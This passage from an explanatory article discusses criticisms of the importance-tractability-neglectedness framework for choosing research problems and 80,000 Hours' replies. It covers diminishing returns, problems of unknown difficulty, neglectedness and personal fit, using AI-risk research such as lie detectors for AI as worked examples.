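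The same critic objects that the percentages cancel out, so the three factors are just a complicated way to write "good done per dollar". That is true, but the factors can be easier to estimate separately. A funder may have no idea how much harm one more grant on deceptive AI would prevent, but may still be able to roughly guess the size of the risk, how many people work on it, and what twice as many could achieve. *Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework* (2025) adds that many objections apply to looser versions of the framework, which is named after the initials of the three factors, and not to the formal one. 80,000 Hours agrees that it is sensible to compare the cost-effectiveness of past projects directly when good data on them exist.

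Some research is useful only once it is finished. An incomplete vaccine, for example, protects nobody, so the critic argues that diminishing returns are mostly irrelevant to such problems. 80,000 Hours replies in effect that a 10% chance of a complete solution counts the same as a certain 10% reduction. Cotton-Barratt's model also covers a single problem of unknown difficulty. If a reliable lie detector for AI systems were equally likely to take 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000 papers, every tenfold increase in work would add one third to the probability of success, so the expected returns would still be roughly logarithmic. This argument doesn't work if researchers know that they need exactly 500 more papers, because then all 500 are equally necessary.

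The critic also worries that people dismiss a problem as soon as they hear it isn't neglected, as some do with climate change. The formula doesn't justify this. If the importance of risk A were 50 instead of 10, its next paper would be worth 0.125, more than the next paper on B, even though A already has 400 papers.

Finally, the best choice of risk depends on the researcher. The critic argues that a few people doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, so how well a person suits a problem may matter more than diminishing returns. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours includes personal fit as a separate factor, and that it can change the result by up to a factor of 100. A researcher who would be five times as productive on risk A as on risk B should choose A, even if work on B would be four times as valuable for someone equally good at both.
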